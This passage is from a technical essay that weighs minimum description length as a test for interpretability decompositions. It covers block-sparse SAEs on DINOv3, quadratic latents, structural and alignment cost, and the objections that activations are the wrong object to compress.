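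The Group Lasso version learns a threshold θ for each block instead of fixing k, and shortens the block's coordinate vector by θ. With θ = 2, a block of length 5 shrinks to length 3 and a block of length 1.5 becomes inactive. A penalty on the sum of the lengths keeps the number of active blocks low, but the number still varies, so Fel and colleagues use its average to compare this version with the others.

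### The cost of naming a group

The main argument for blocks in terms of bits is older than SAEs. Huang, Zhang and Metaxas (2009), in *Learning with Structured Sparsity*, studied how to explain a signal with a few out of p known vectors when some combinations are more likely than others. They define the coding complexity of a set F of nonzero coefficients as

c(F) = |F| + cl(F),

where |F| is the number of coefficients and cl(F) is the number of bits that identify the set. The values of 2^(−cl(F)), added up over all possible sets, may not exceed 1. This is the condition for a real code with those lengths to exist, and it means that shorter names for some sets must be paid for with longer names for others.

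For vectors divided into m groups, the group code uses log₂(2m) bits for each group it selects and assigns infinite length to any set that is not a union of whole groups. With 12,288 vectors in 4,096 groups of three, selecting 16 groups takes 16 × 13 = 208 bits, while selecting the same 48 vectors individually takes 700 bits. Huang and colleagues show that signals with low coding complexity can be estimated more accurately, or recovered from fewer measurements. They avoid calling their method MDL because its penalty differs from the standard MDL penalty.

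Their group code requires the groups to be known in advance, whereas Fel and colleagues have to learn them. Learning the groups need not lengthen the message, because listing the dictionary block by block already tells the receiver which atoms belong together. But real concepts may not fit the learned groups, in which case the code needs extra blocks.

Fel and colleagues use a tighter count that ignores the order of the blocks. Choosing k of G blocks takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of possible sets. For 16 of 4,096 blocks, this is about 148 bits. An SAE that can activate any 48 of the same 12,288 atoms needs about 449. The block code therefore saves 301 bits per activation, provided that the atoms in each active block are needed together.

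### The whole description

The support is one of four terms in the description length. The table shows how Fel and colleagues calculate each term and gives a rough example for a million activations, with G = 4,096, k = 16 and b = 3. The example assumes that the blocks capture 80% of the activations' variance, shared evenly among the 48 active coordinates, and that the tolerated error is the remaining 20%.

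| Term | Formula | Example, bits per activation |
|---|---|---|
| Support | log₂ C(G, k) | 148 |
| Coordinates | Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ ½ log₂(1 + σ²ᵢⱼ/δ) | about 145 |
| Residual | Σⱼ ½ log₂(1 + ρⱼ/δ) | up to 384 |
| Dictionary | ½ · G · b(d − b) · log₂ N / N | 94 |

In the second row, pᵢ is the fraction of activations for which block i is on, and σ²ᵢⱼ are the variances of its coordinates along perpendicular axes when it is on. Computing description length as if the coordinates were Gaussian ignores any curve they may trace inside the block.

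In the third row, ρⱼ is the variance of the residual along the j-th of the 768 axes. The dictionary term uses ½ log₂ N bits per number, the same precision as Ramírez and Sapiro's. It counts b(d − b) numbers per block instead of b × d because the receiver needs only the subspace, not the particular b vectors the sender used to span it. With b = 1, the dictionary would take 31 bits instead of 94. With a billion activations, both figures would be below 0.2 bits.

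In this example, the residual term can be larger than the support term, which Fel and colleagues call the largest, because they use a smoothed rate. Under the exact Gaussian formula, a residual spread evenly at the tolerated level takes no bits. The smoothed formula assigns it half a bit for each of the 768 axes, or 384 bits in total. If a better dictionary halves that residual, so that it captures 90% of the variance, the total falls to 225 bits. This saves 159 bits, even though the original residual was already within tolerance.

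Larger blocks always leave a smaller residual at a fixed G and k, so the smoothing tends to favour them. Fel and colleagues chose the smoothing because it makes the best block size less sensitive to the tolerance. Publishing the same totals under the exact formula would show how much of the blocks' advantage depends on the smoothing.

### The experiment on DINOv3

Fel and colleagues trained all three versions on activations from the last layer of DINOv3 (d = 768). They tried nine block sizes from 1 to 32, dictionaries of 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and 8 to 64 active blocks. They excluded combinations with more than 160,000 atoms or 400 active coordinates, which left 96 for each version and 288 in all. They measured the variances on held-out activations.

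Description length was computed at four tolerances: 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the variance. The main result uses the 20% level, at which simple classifiers trained on the activations still work about as well as before. The Grassmannian version gave its shortest descriptions with a block size b between 2 and 4. For every dictionary size and every number of active blocks, some block size above 1 took fewer bits than b = 1. The best b shrank as G grew, presumably because a large dictionary can cover one concept with several small blocks.

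The other versions support the conclusion less clearly. For the Vanilla version, the best block size was 1, 2 or 3, depending on the setting. Where it was 1, single directions gave the shortest code, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that all three versions describe the activations more compactly than single directions do. The Group Lasso version allowed the largest blocks but left more residual to encode.

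The minima were also shallow and the grid was coarse, so Fel and colleagues consider only the direction of the effect reliable, not any particular value of b.

The difference between the versions matters because each has its own baseline. The Grassmannian version with b = 1 is an SAE whose encoder must be the transpose of its decoder. Most SAEs have no such restriction, and a free encoder can learn to compensate for atoms that overlap. The clearest result in favour of blocks therefore comes from a comparison with a restricted SAE. The weakest comes from the Vanilla version, whose baseline is closer to the SAEs that researchers use.

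### Is the comparison with single directions fair?

Each published curve holds G and k fixed and varies the block size b. The point at b = 3 has three times as many atoms and active numbers as the point at b = 1, but uses the same number of bits to record which blocks are active. No curve therefore shows the 301 bits saved in the earlier example. The curves show whether a larger block removes more bits from the residual than it adds to the coordinates and the dictionary.

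The comparison is still valid, because the description length includes the larger dictionary's extra numbers. Fel and colleagues report that the Grassmannian block code beats the SAE at every combination of G and k. If so, it also beats the best SAE in the grid. But the SAEs in the grid have at most 32,768 atoms and 64 active numbers, while the block codes have up to 131,072 atoms and 384 active numbers. If the SAE's description was still getting shorter at those limits, a larger SAE might have done better.

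The grid also contains codes that match in both respects, which would test the support saving directly:

| b | G | k | Atoms | Active numbers | Support, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 64 | 32,768 | 64 | 664 |
| 2 | 16,384 | 32 | 32,768 | 64 | 330 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 16 | 32,768 | 64 | 164 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 8 | 32,768 | 64 | 81 |

The dictionaries take almost the same number of bits in all four rows. There is no matching SAE for b = 3, where the Grassmannian optimum tends to lie, because every G and k in the grid is a power of two.

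Fel and colleagues discuss the curves and not these matched sets, but the formula allows a rough comparison of b = 1 with b = 4. The SAE (b = 1) needs 500 more bits than the block code (b = 4) to specify the support, but it will probably reconstruct better because it can combine its atoms freely. Suppose the block code captures 80% of the variance. Its residual then takes at most 384 bits, so even an SAE with perfect reconstruction could match the block code's total only if its 64 strengths took at least 116 fewer bits than the block code's 64 coordinates. If the SAE captured 85% of the variance instead, and both residuals were spread evenly, it would save only about 74 bits on the residual, and the block code would very likely have the shorter description.

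A block code would have the shorter description mainly because of the bits counted for the SAE's support. The figure of 664 bits assumes that all sets of 64 atoms are equally likely. If the atoms tend to fire in fixed groups, a sender could name the groups and save most of the difference without changing the SAE. If they don't, 664 bits is closer to correct, but a block code should then have trouble reconstructing the activations with so few blocks. Measuring how often an SAE's atoms fire together would show which is the case, but the description lengths for DINOv3 do not include that measurement.

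Ayonrinde and colleagues require that people can understand each atom separately, which rules out exploiting such patterns in an ordinary SAE. A block can exploit them openly by making the group the unit that a person has to understand.

### How many dimensions a concept uses

A block need not use all of its b dimensions, so the best value of b is not necessarily the number of dimensions that a concept occupies. Fel and colleagues measured that number with the stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along its strongest axis. The stable rank is 1 if the block uses a single axis and b if it uses b axes equally.

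In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that the mean stable rank across 32,000 DINOv3 concepts levelled off at about 3 and stayed between 2 and 4 even when blocks had 16 dimensions available. They suggest that this is unsurprising for a vision model, since photographs are projections of a three-dimensional world.

The effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the variances, gives weak axes more weight than the stable rank does and comes out much larger. Fel and colleagues report an effective rank of about 0.6 to 0.66 of the maximum, or around ten dimensions, for 16-dimensional blocks in the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions. The two results are compatible. For example, a block with a variance of 15 along one axis and 2 along each of fifteen others has a stable rank of 3 and an effective rank of 11.5. Whether such a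 block is "three-dimensional" depends on whether the weak axes matter, which in a bit count depends on δ.

The dimension of a block can also differ from that of a concept. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* tested the Grassmannian version on synthetic data with 128 known concepts. Some concepts split across two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as concepts. The two blocks began by learning the same concept and then diverged until each held a nearly perpendicular part of it, which made the concept look smaller than it was. In other cases, a three-dimensional block absorbed up to three unrelated one-dimensional concepts, making them look larger than they were. On DINOv3 and CLIP, a model that relates images to text, most of the concepts tested were spread over several blocks.

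If concepts differ in dimension, the shortest code should use blocks of different sizes. The same paper tried this with a mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks. Larger blocks tend to have longer coordinate vectors, so they were usually activated instead of smaller ones. Subtracting a penalty proportional to each block's dimension, which the paper calls an "MDL score", did not solve the problem. The researchers calculated that the right assignment of concepts to blocks would have given a smaller error than equal-sized blocks, but training never reached that assignment. Once a concept had settled in a block of the wrong size, moving it would have increased the error for a long time before reducing it. Dalili and Mahdavi instead use a penalty during training to reduce the number of dimensions each block uses.

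### Results beyond image models

Several groups have since applied blocks to other networks, though they mostly measured something other than description length. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) has the best-matched comparison. It used Vanilla blocks on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its main experiments compare 21 active blocks of three directions each with 63 active atoms, using about the same dictionary size and the same training procedure.

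Removing one block changed the robot's predicted movement more than removing one atom did, and a single block was a better predictor of quantities such as the gripper's position. Part of this advantage arises because a block contains three numbers and an atom only one. The researchers also changed which object the robot reached for by editing its representation of the image. This took an average of 20 blocks or 36 atoms, but the blocks used more numbers, about 61 against 36. In new scenes, the atoms reproduced 97% of the intended effect and the blocks 85%. The mean stable rank of 16-dimensional blocks was about 5.3, higher than on DINOv3, so a dimension of around three may not hold for other networks.

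Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be the wrong assumption for language and video, where concepts may be hierarchical or change over time. Dalili and Mahdavi ran the closest test, training a similar block method on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In Mistral, one block contained all twelve months arranged in a ring. With matched budgets on GPT-2, blocks showed less absorption, a fault in which an atom for a general concept fails to fire because a more specific atom fires instead. A few block coordinates also predicted the members of a concept family more accurately than a few SAE strengths did. But the blocks reconstructed the activations less well, which would add bits to the residual and offset some of the bits saved on the support. Only a total bit count at a fixed tolerance could show which effect is larger.

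A smaller example shows why the support formula needs checking on language models. The model card *bsf_070926* (2026) describes a Vanilla dictionary for Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba, with 4,096 blocks of 64 directions and 16 blocks active at a time. It captures 86.5% of the variance. Only 362 of the blocks fire to any extent, and about eight of those are active almost all the time and carry around half of the signal. The formula gives 148 bits for the support. A sender who knew which blocks were unused and which eight were almost always active would only need to specify the other eight from about 354, which takes 52 bits. This is about a third of what the formula gives, because the blocks are far from equally likely to fire.

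*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) already cites shorter descriptions as an established benefit of blocks. But the evidence comes from one layer of one image model, and the size of the benefit depends on which version of the method is the baseline.

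## The case for counting the complexity of the form itself

All the bit counts so far describe decompositions with a linear decoder, whose length is easy to calculate. A nonlinear decoder can turn a few numbers into a complicated shape, so a short code may only mean that the decoder contains more of the information. Some researchers therefore argue that a fair comparison must also count the bits needed to describe the kind of function the decoder uses.

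### How a decoder can hide complexity

Suppose that 1,000 activations lie in a plane that the receiver already knows. Sending two coordinates at 7 bits each takes 14 bits per activation. A flexible decoder could trace one long curve through all 1,000 points, and the sender would then need only 10 bits to identify each point on the curve. This code is shorter only because the decoder now stores the data. Describing the curve takes 2,000 coordinates, or 14,000 bits, so the full message takes 24 bits per activation.

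If the points lie on a circle, the curved decoder is better. The centre and radius are three numbers, which take 21 bits in total, and a point's position on the circle takes about 8.7 bits at the same precision. But the receiver must also know that the three numbers describe a circle and not, say, a parabola, and it is unclear how many bits that should take. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states a limit that applies to any answer: at most 2ᵏ functions can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A language that gives circles a short description must therefore give some other shapes longer ones.

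If we don't count the complexity of a nonlinear function, the function can make a network appear to carry out an algorithm that it doesn't. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers choose a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, change a variable through the map, and check whether the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm. Most researchers use linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any nonlinear map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network passes the test for every algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights scored 100% on the test for a task that requires working out which person in a sentence receives an object. The models could not do the task, so the map must have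 supplied the algorithm.

They conclude that without the restriction to linear maps, there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They also find that models with more training need simpler maps for a perfect score. The map's complexity therefore contains information about the network, which is a reason to measure it.

A nonlinear decoder can also add little to the description length. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary SAE encoder and adds terms to the decoder for pairs and triples of active atoms. In the paper's example, "star" and "coffee" together can produce "Starbucks", which a plain sum cannot distinguish from a text that mentions both. By the paper's formula, the extra terms add about 690,000 parameters for GPT-2. At 8 bits per parameter, spread over a million activations, that is 5.5 bits per activation, compared with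 over a thousand for the SAE's code. Reconstruction error stayed about the same, so the total description length hardly changes. However, the atoms' strengths predicted labelled properties of the text about 8% better.

However, an atom's contribution now depends on which other atoms are active, so the decomposition no longer meets Ayonrinde and colleagues' requirement that people can understand each atom separately. Even a function that takes few bits to store can therefore make the decomposition harder to interpret.

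### Quadratic latents

Dooms and colleagues looked for a nonlinear form that is flexible but still easy to measure. They chose quadratic functions, which they call latents, of the form xᵀWx, where W is a table of coefficients. Together, the latents reconstruct xxᵀ instead of x. The team adapted the design from gated linear units, components of many language models that multiply two projections of their input. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that without its nonlinear gate, such a unit is equivalent to a three-dimensional array of weights, so researchers can analyse it without running it on data.

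A latent with a single direction, (wᵀx)², is small inside a slab between two parallel planes and large on either side. Adding a second square gives an ellipsoid, while subtracting one gives a hyperboloid, with the latent large when x extends along the first direction but not the second.

Dooms and colleagues compare three versions. In the atomic version, each latent has one direction. In the composite version, latents combine directions from a shared set of 16,384, using an average of about 16 each. In the quadratic version, latents can combine any number of directions.

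They argue that polynomials have a well-defined description length that does not depend on the data. The sum of two quadratic functions is another quadratic, and its coefficients are the sums of theirs. Researchers can therefore add latents, compare them and work out their shapes from the coefficients alone. Every quadratic latent also has exactly one symmetric table W, so it is clear which table to count. Most other nonlinear functions have no such standard form. Very different sets of weights can compute the same function, and researchers may have to test many inputs to find out what that function is.

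A table of coefficients has no length in bits until someone chooses a precision and a code, and Dooms and colleagues did not compute that length. As a rough estimate, at 8 bits per number, the shared directions take 268 million bits in both of the larger versions. The composite version's mixing weights add about 3 million bits, including their positions. The quadratic version's weights add 1,074 million, which makes its dictionary about five times as long as the composite version's. To make up for this, the quadratic version would have to save over 1,000 bits per activation elsewhere if there were a million activations, but only about one bit per activation if there were a billion.

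### What the reconstruction results show

On Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, the quadratic version had the lowest error, followed by the composite and then the atomic. Results on two other small models were similar. But each version can express everything the stricter ones can, so we would expect this order whether or not the activations contain quadratic structure. Training also found simple latents only when the design required them. The quadratic latents used nearly all the dimensions available to them, whereas five dimensions captured most composite latents well.

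The best figure comes from an earlier study, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025), in which a model trained on 256 million tokens reached an error of 0.14. This is the error in xxᵀ, which is about twice the error in x, so an ordinary SAE would need an error of about 0.07 to match it. Both papers report that their models outperform an SAE on most layers after this correction.

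That comparison does not hold code length fixed. The SAE in the 2026 paper can use 32 atoms at a time, but the bilinear latents have no cutoff, so all 8,192 can contribute. When Dooms and Gauderis kept only the strongest latents, they needed more than 500 of 16,384 to match their other bilinear models. At 7 bits per value, 500 latents take about 6,700 bits, including those that identify which latents are active. An SAE with 50 active atoms takes about 840 bits, and the raw activation takes 7,168. The 500 latents gave a smaller error than the SAE, but their code is barely shorter than the raw activation.

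A better code might change this, but nobody has published a count of the bits it would need. A sparsity penalty made the latents in the 2025 study much more selective without increasing the error, and values that are nearly always close to zero take very few bits to encode.

Dooms and colleagues also prove that quadratic latents are far more selective than linear ones at the same threshold. For a random activation with 1,024 dimensions and length 1, (wᵀx)² exceeds 0.5 about 10⁻⁵⁶ times as often as wᵀx does. Most of this gap comes from the choice of threshold. The square exceeds 0.5 only when the absolute value of wᵀx exceeds about 0.71, and a linear atom with a threshold of 0.71 would be active even less often than the quadratic one. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect a shorter code.

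Dooms and colleagues tested stability by comparing bilinear autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by only 15–50%, but the structure they captured together agreed by over 90% when the penalties were similar. Individual latents agreed even less between the atomic, composite and quadratic versions, but overall agreement remained high. Many different dictionaries can therefore capture nearly the same structure. Dooms and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask which decomposition is most interpretable at a competitive error, rather than which is true. Description length could help with that choice, but only if it differs between dictionaries by more than the uncertainty in the count.

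### Structural cost and alignment cost

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general way to count complexity. It treats a network as a diagram in which boxes perform computations and wires carry the results between them. An explanation describes every box in terms that a person understands.

Gauderis and colleagues divide the description length of the network's behaviour into two parts. Complexity is the length of the explanation, and faithfulness is measured by the length of the corrections needed to recover what the network does. Because researchers have the network itself and not just noisy observations of it, Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the least complex explanation within that limit, instead of adding the two lengths. Calling every box "a mathematical function" would be true but useless,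 so each box's description must be detailed enough to reconstruct what the box computes.

The complexity of an explanation depends on who is reading it, so they replace it with an upper bound:

length of the explanation ≤ structural cost + alignment cost.

The structural cost is the number of bits needed to describe the diagram and the function in each box. It depends only on the network and the chosen code, so a computer can minimise it. The alignment cost is the number of bits needed to translate what the boxes compute into terms the reader understands, so it varies between readers and is larger when the boxes compute things unlike the concepts a reader already knows.

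The proof is that anyone who has the diagram, the functions and the translation can work out the explanation. For Kolmogorov complexity, such steps hold only up to a constant, which the theorem omits. Since the sum is an upper bound, lowering it does not guarantee that the shortest possible explanation gets shorter.

Suppose a researcher replaces several linear boxes with one quadratic box and saves 500 bits of structure. If the reader then needs 800 more bits to understand what the new box does, the total rises by 300 bits. Under what Gauderis and colleagues call the parsimony criterion, simplifying the structure shortens the total if and only if it saves at least as many bits of structure as it adds to the alignment cost. This follows from the definition of the total, but it doesn't show whether real simplifications meet the condition.

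They guarantee that the condition holds by assuming that the code always gives a lower structural cost to whichever of two networks has the lower alignment cost. Shortening the structure then cannot make the translation longer. They suggest favouring sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical structures, which they expect people to find easier to interpret. But to know that a code satisfies the assumption, we would already need to know which structures people find easier to interpret, so the guarantee doesn't settle that question.

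Gauderis and colleagues have not tested the condition on people or on a real network. Their only bit count is for a toy classifier that recognises two animals and two colours from 64 inputs. They assign 8 bits to each parameter and 16 to each box or wire. The last column of the table shows the result at 80 bits per box or wire.

| Version of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Bits at 16 | Bits at 80 |
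|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dense layer | 3 | 256 | 2,096 | 2,288 |
| Colour pathway mixed with the animal pathway | 10 | 208 | 1,824 | 2,464 |
| Separate pathways | 9 | 200 | 1,744 | 2,320 |

Separating the mixed pathways always shortens the description, because it removes a wire and eight parameters. But once a box or wire takes more than about 75 bits, the single dense layer has the shortest description, even though it does not show how the classifier separates animals from colours. The comparison with the dense layer therefore depends on the exact constants, which Gauderis and colleagues say matter less than the direction of the inequality.

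### Every price list is a choice of language

The same problem arises for whole classes of functions. A circle takes one short table in a language of quadratic functions, while a language of flat boundaries needs a polygon with more sides as the accuracy increases. But if weekdays are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues found in Llama, seven directions describe them easily, whereas a single quadratic function has at most two peaks around the circle. The choice of language can therefore determine in advance which kind of concept looks simple. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a general measure of the computational simplicity of a network's components as an open problem.

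Kolmogorov complexity removes this arbitrariness only up to a constant, which is roughly the length of a program that translates one description language into the other. This constant can easily be thousands of bits, far more than the 352 bits separating the dense classifier from the one with separate pathways, so it is a serious problem when researchers compare small structures. It matters less when they compare codes for large datasets, because 10,000 bits spread over a million activations is only 0.01 bits per activation.

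Practical codes lack this guarantee. A fixed rule such as "8 bits per coefficient" cannot send a translator once and then switch to the other language. If the rule has no short description of a circle, it needs extra bits for every circular concept. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that any practical code gives only an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, so the object with the smaller bound may be the more complex one.

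In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) tried to restore the guarantee for transformers, the networks behind most language models. They proved that codes exist whose shortest description approaches the best possible length, up to a constant, as the network grows. They acknowledged that the constant becomes negligible only for datasets that are complex enough, and that training may not find the shortest description.

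Their experiment shows how large the second problem can be. The task was to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A transformer trained from random weights with their objective took 2.8 million bits to describe, while one with weights they had set by hand took about 870 bits. Both got every training example right, but only the hand-built one worked reliably on longer strings. A trained decoder may therefore seem complex because training missed a simpler one.

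Prequential coding avoids assigning a number of bits to the function itself. The sender and receiver train the same model as the data arrive and use it to predict each new item, so the sender only has to transmit what the model failed to predict. Memorising old activations does not help a decoder predict new ones, and a flexible decoder that learns slowly needs more bits at the start. But the resulting code length depends on the learning algorithm, according to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026). Variational coding, the main alternative for neural networks, depends strongly on the assumed distribution of the weights, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

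Gauderis and colleagues accept that the choice of code is subjective but argue that it can still be useful. A researcher who expects sparse structures to be easier for people to understand can build that expectation into the code. A researcher who doesn't want to treat the expectation as a belief can instead use what Grünwald and Roos call a luckiness function, which gives shorter descriptions when the data have the hoped-for structure. If the data lack that structure, the code is longer than it could have been, but its worst-case guarantees still hold.

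This is a good defence of using a subjective code to compress data, but a weaker defence of using one to choose between forms. Those guarantees limit the number of wasted bits but don't ensure that two decompositions keep the same order when the code changes. Researchers could address this by reporting the range of code lengths per part for which their preferred form gives the shorter total description, such as "up to 75 bits per box or wire" for the toy classifier.

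## The case that activations are the wrong thing to compress

All the codes so far describe activations, whether their parts are directions, blocks or quadratic functions. Some researchers object that activations are only the intermediate results of a computation, and that the shortest description of them doesn't necessarily reflect how the network produces them or what it does with them next. On this view, counting the bits needed to describe activations can't settle which decomposition is right.

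Two networks could compute identical activations at one layer but have different weights after it. The later layers of one network might respond to the exact position on the weekday circle, while those of the other might respond only to seven separate values. The description length of the shared activations ranks the decompositions in the same order for both networks.

### Three things to describe

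*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* accepts that interpretability needs short descriptions and considers what they should describe. Dictionary learning shortens the description of the activations, which consists of the active atoms and their strengths. The paper's own method, parameter decomposition, shortens the description of the weights that the network needs for a given input. The paper treats this as a proxy too. Its ultimate goal is a short description of the forward pass, which is the whole computation from input to output, including the nonlinear steps.

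The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to another. Training looks for pieces where each input needs only a few, and removing any combination of the others leaves the output almost unchanged. An adversarial search looks for combinations that break this rule. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 pieces remained in use, and most of those examined had a recognisable role. An average token needed 205 pieces. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. A longer adversarial search of 160 steps could still ruin the output by removing supposedly unnecessary pieces.

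Bit counts are little help in comparing this description with an SAE's. Naming 205 of 10,000 pieces takes about 1,440 bits, close to the 1,405 for the GPT-2 SAE, but the pieces cover the weight matrices in all four layers of a network, while the SAE covers the activations at a single layer. A receiver also needs the input to use the list of pieces.

Parameter decomposition assumes less about form than a dictionary does, because any combination of pieces is a possible set of weights for the original network. The choice between single directions and groups still arises, because one mechanism may need several pieces. The researchers group the pieces by minimising a description length, with a setting that trades the number of groups against their complexity. They did not tune that setting carefully and rarely used the groups.

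Memorising is a danger here too. If every training input had its own piece of weights, built to produce the right output for that input alone, each input would need only one piece, much as each of a billion memorised activations needs only an index. The removal test excludes this solution without counting bits. It requires that the output stay the same whether the pieces an input doesn't need are switched on or off, and pieces built for other inputs would change the output if left on.

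### Features that do not form a dictionary

Lucius Bushnaq, the paper's first author, has argued separately that the features a network uses need not form a dictionary for its activations, even if each feature is a single number that later layers read along a single direction.

His example is a language model that stores 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace. The subspace is spanned by fifty directions for attributes such as size, furriness and length of tail, so "elephant" is a particular combination of those attributes. Some circuits (sets of weights that do one job) read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the size direction, which may also represent the size of houses and economies. The network therefore uses 1,050 features, one for each animal and each attribute.

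We can write the activation as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes, but adding both sums gives a vector twice as long as the activation. Halving all the strengths corrects the length, but the strengths then no longer equal the numbers the circuits read. A circuit that reads the elephant direction would appear to get half its input from the elephant atom and the other half from fifty attributes.

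Describing an activation as one of 1,000 animals takes 17 bits (10 to name the animal and 7 for its strength), while describing it with fifty attribute values at 7 bits each takes 350. The animal description is shorter even if most of the circuits read attributes. Describing those circuits as well would favour the attributes, because a circuit that reads size has one connection to the attributes and up to 1,000 to the animals.

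Some readers objected that if an elephant is just a sum of attributes, the attributes are the real units. Bushnaq replied that the circuits for elephant facts would still look like a mess, with fifty connections each. Another suggestion was to keep all 1,050 directions and describe each activation with whichever ones give the shortest description. An ordinary rabbit would be "rabbit", and an unusually cute one would be "rabbit" plus a little "cute". That would be a good code, but the strength of "cute" would measure only how much cuter the rabbit is than a normal one, while a circuit that reads cuteness receives the rabbit's total cuteness.

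The example proves that choosing a list by bit count can lead to one that misdescribes many of the circuits, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Bushnaq suspects it is common, because he sees no reason for all of a network's circuits to share one set of directions.

### Structure that comes from the data

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which its computations use. If a decomposition gives a short code for the activations, that is direct evidence only that it has found features of the activations.

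The discussion under *activation space interpretability may be doomed* contains an example of the difference. Suppose the data lie on a complicated curve in a plane, and a layer rotates the plane. The layer applies the same rotation to every point, on the curve or off it, so the computation doesn't depend on the curve. Yet a code for the activations will be shorter if it stores the curve, as with the circle in the earlier example. Training the decomposition on activations from both sides of the layer doesn't help, because both contain the curve.

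Networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, are a more realistic case. Researchers often score an SAE by generating a written explanation of each atom and measuring how well it matches the atom's activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores fail to separate trained networks from random ones. These scores are not bit counts, but the structure that produces a good score in a random network must come from the data or the architecture, and it could also shorten a code. Researchers could control for this by repeating a bit count on a copy of the network with random weights and attributing only the trained network's additional saving to training.

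The weekday ring that Gupta and colleagues studied in Llama may be an example from a trained network, since moving along it hardly affected the model's prediction. A code that relies on positions between the days would use structure that hardly matters for this prediction, though another task might depend on it.

### The defence of activations

Several people defended activations in that discussion. A layer's activations are easy to observe, and they contain the information the rest of the network needs for its prediction. Researchers can also change a candidate part and check whether the output changes as expected. They can set the tolerance on the network's predictions instead of on the activations, as Ayonrinde and colleagues allow. And even if an SAE has an atom for "red square" where the network uses "red" and "square" separately, we still learn from the atom that the network represents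 both concepts.

The post answers that most of these points apply equally well to individual neurons, which reproduce the activations perfectly but few people find readable. It also argues that anyone who needs information about later computation to find the right parts has conceded the main point.

This is partly a dispute about what counts as activation-based. The post's definition excludes SAEs trained on their effect on the output, so a defender can accept the criticism and keep using them. But a tolerance on the output restricts only what a code may leave out, not how it divides up what it keeps. In Bushnaq's example, the list of animals and the list of attributes each reconstruct the activation exactly, so neither changes the output. Experiments that push the activation along each direction would be more informative, because they would show that the network uses both lists.

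Description length still has a role, but a smaller one. If blocks describe a layer's activations in fewer bits than single directions do, the activations contain some regularity that blocks capture and that later layers could use. Experiments on the network are needed to find out whether later layers do use it.

### The network together with its dataset

Lee Sharkey, who also co-wrote the parameter paper, was an early advocate of SAEs. His research agenda, *Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024), judged methods by how accurately and briefly they describe a network. He credited the SAE's sparsity penalty with shortening the description.

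Erik Jenner, another AI safety researcher, doubted this in the comments. An SAE adds parts and leaves an error, so it was not obvious to him that it gave a shorter description of the network than the weights did. If some loss of accuracy is acceptable, training a smaller network could also shorten the description. And a very wide SAE might have only one atom active at a time, so each description would be short but unhelpful.

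Sharkey replied that the network should be compressed together with its dataset. The same weights can carry out different computations on different inputs, so he thinks of the combined size as growing with the product of the two. Listing one atom for every input would be a bad description because the list would grow as fast as the data. Regularities in how the network treats its inputs would allow a shorter list that grows more slowly. He thinks a smaller network with the same performance would not help, since it would presumably pack the same computations into fewer weights.

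Jenner asked what counts as a description of the network and the dataset, and tried three definitions. Under the first, any computer program that outputs both counts, and SAEs are very unlikely to be competitive. The second counts the parameters in a fixed graph of linear maps, which seemed to leave out the data. The third counts the connections in a circuit that approximates the network on the dataset. It seemed the best of the three, but he saw no clear reason why SAEs would beat even the original network. He and Sharkey agreed that one could describe the network and dataset by listing which parts are active on each input. Jenner still worried that the result depended heavily on which parts were allowed, and that nobody had a good account of "part", "active" or "compress". Sharkey also wanted a formal version, but did not feel well placed to supply one.

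The numbers for GPT-2 support Jenner. Its 124 million parameters take about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each, and a billion tokens of text take at most 15.6 billion bits. A receiver who is allowed to run the network can compute every activation from these, so the message takes 17.6 bits per activation, with no error beyond rounding. The SAE's code takes about 80 times as many bits and still leaves an error. The SAE can give the shorter description only under a rule that forbids running the network, and the reason for such a rule is that a person would learn nothing from receiving the parameters and text.

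Sharkey kept working on both kinds of description. He was a mentor on the project in which Ayonrinde and colleagues applied MDL to SAEs that summer. Filan (2025) interviewed him in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP about an early parameter decomposition method, from a paper whose title includes "Minimizing Mechanistic Description Length".

### Proofs as descriptions

Jason Gross, who works on software verification as well as interpretability, suggested in a comment on Sharkey's post that an explanation could be defined as a formal proof. The rules of a proof system determine which steps are allowed, and a proof has a length. The proof also has to be about what the network does, so a pattern in the activations that plays no part in the computation doesn't necessarily shorten it.

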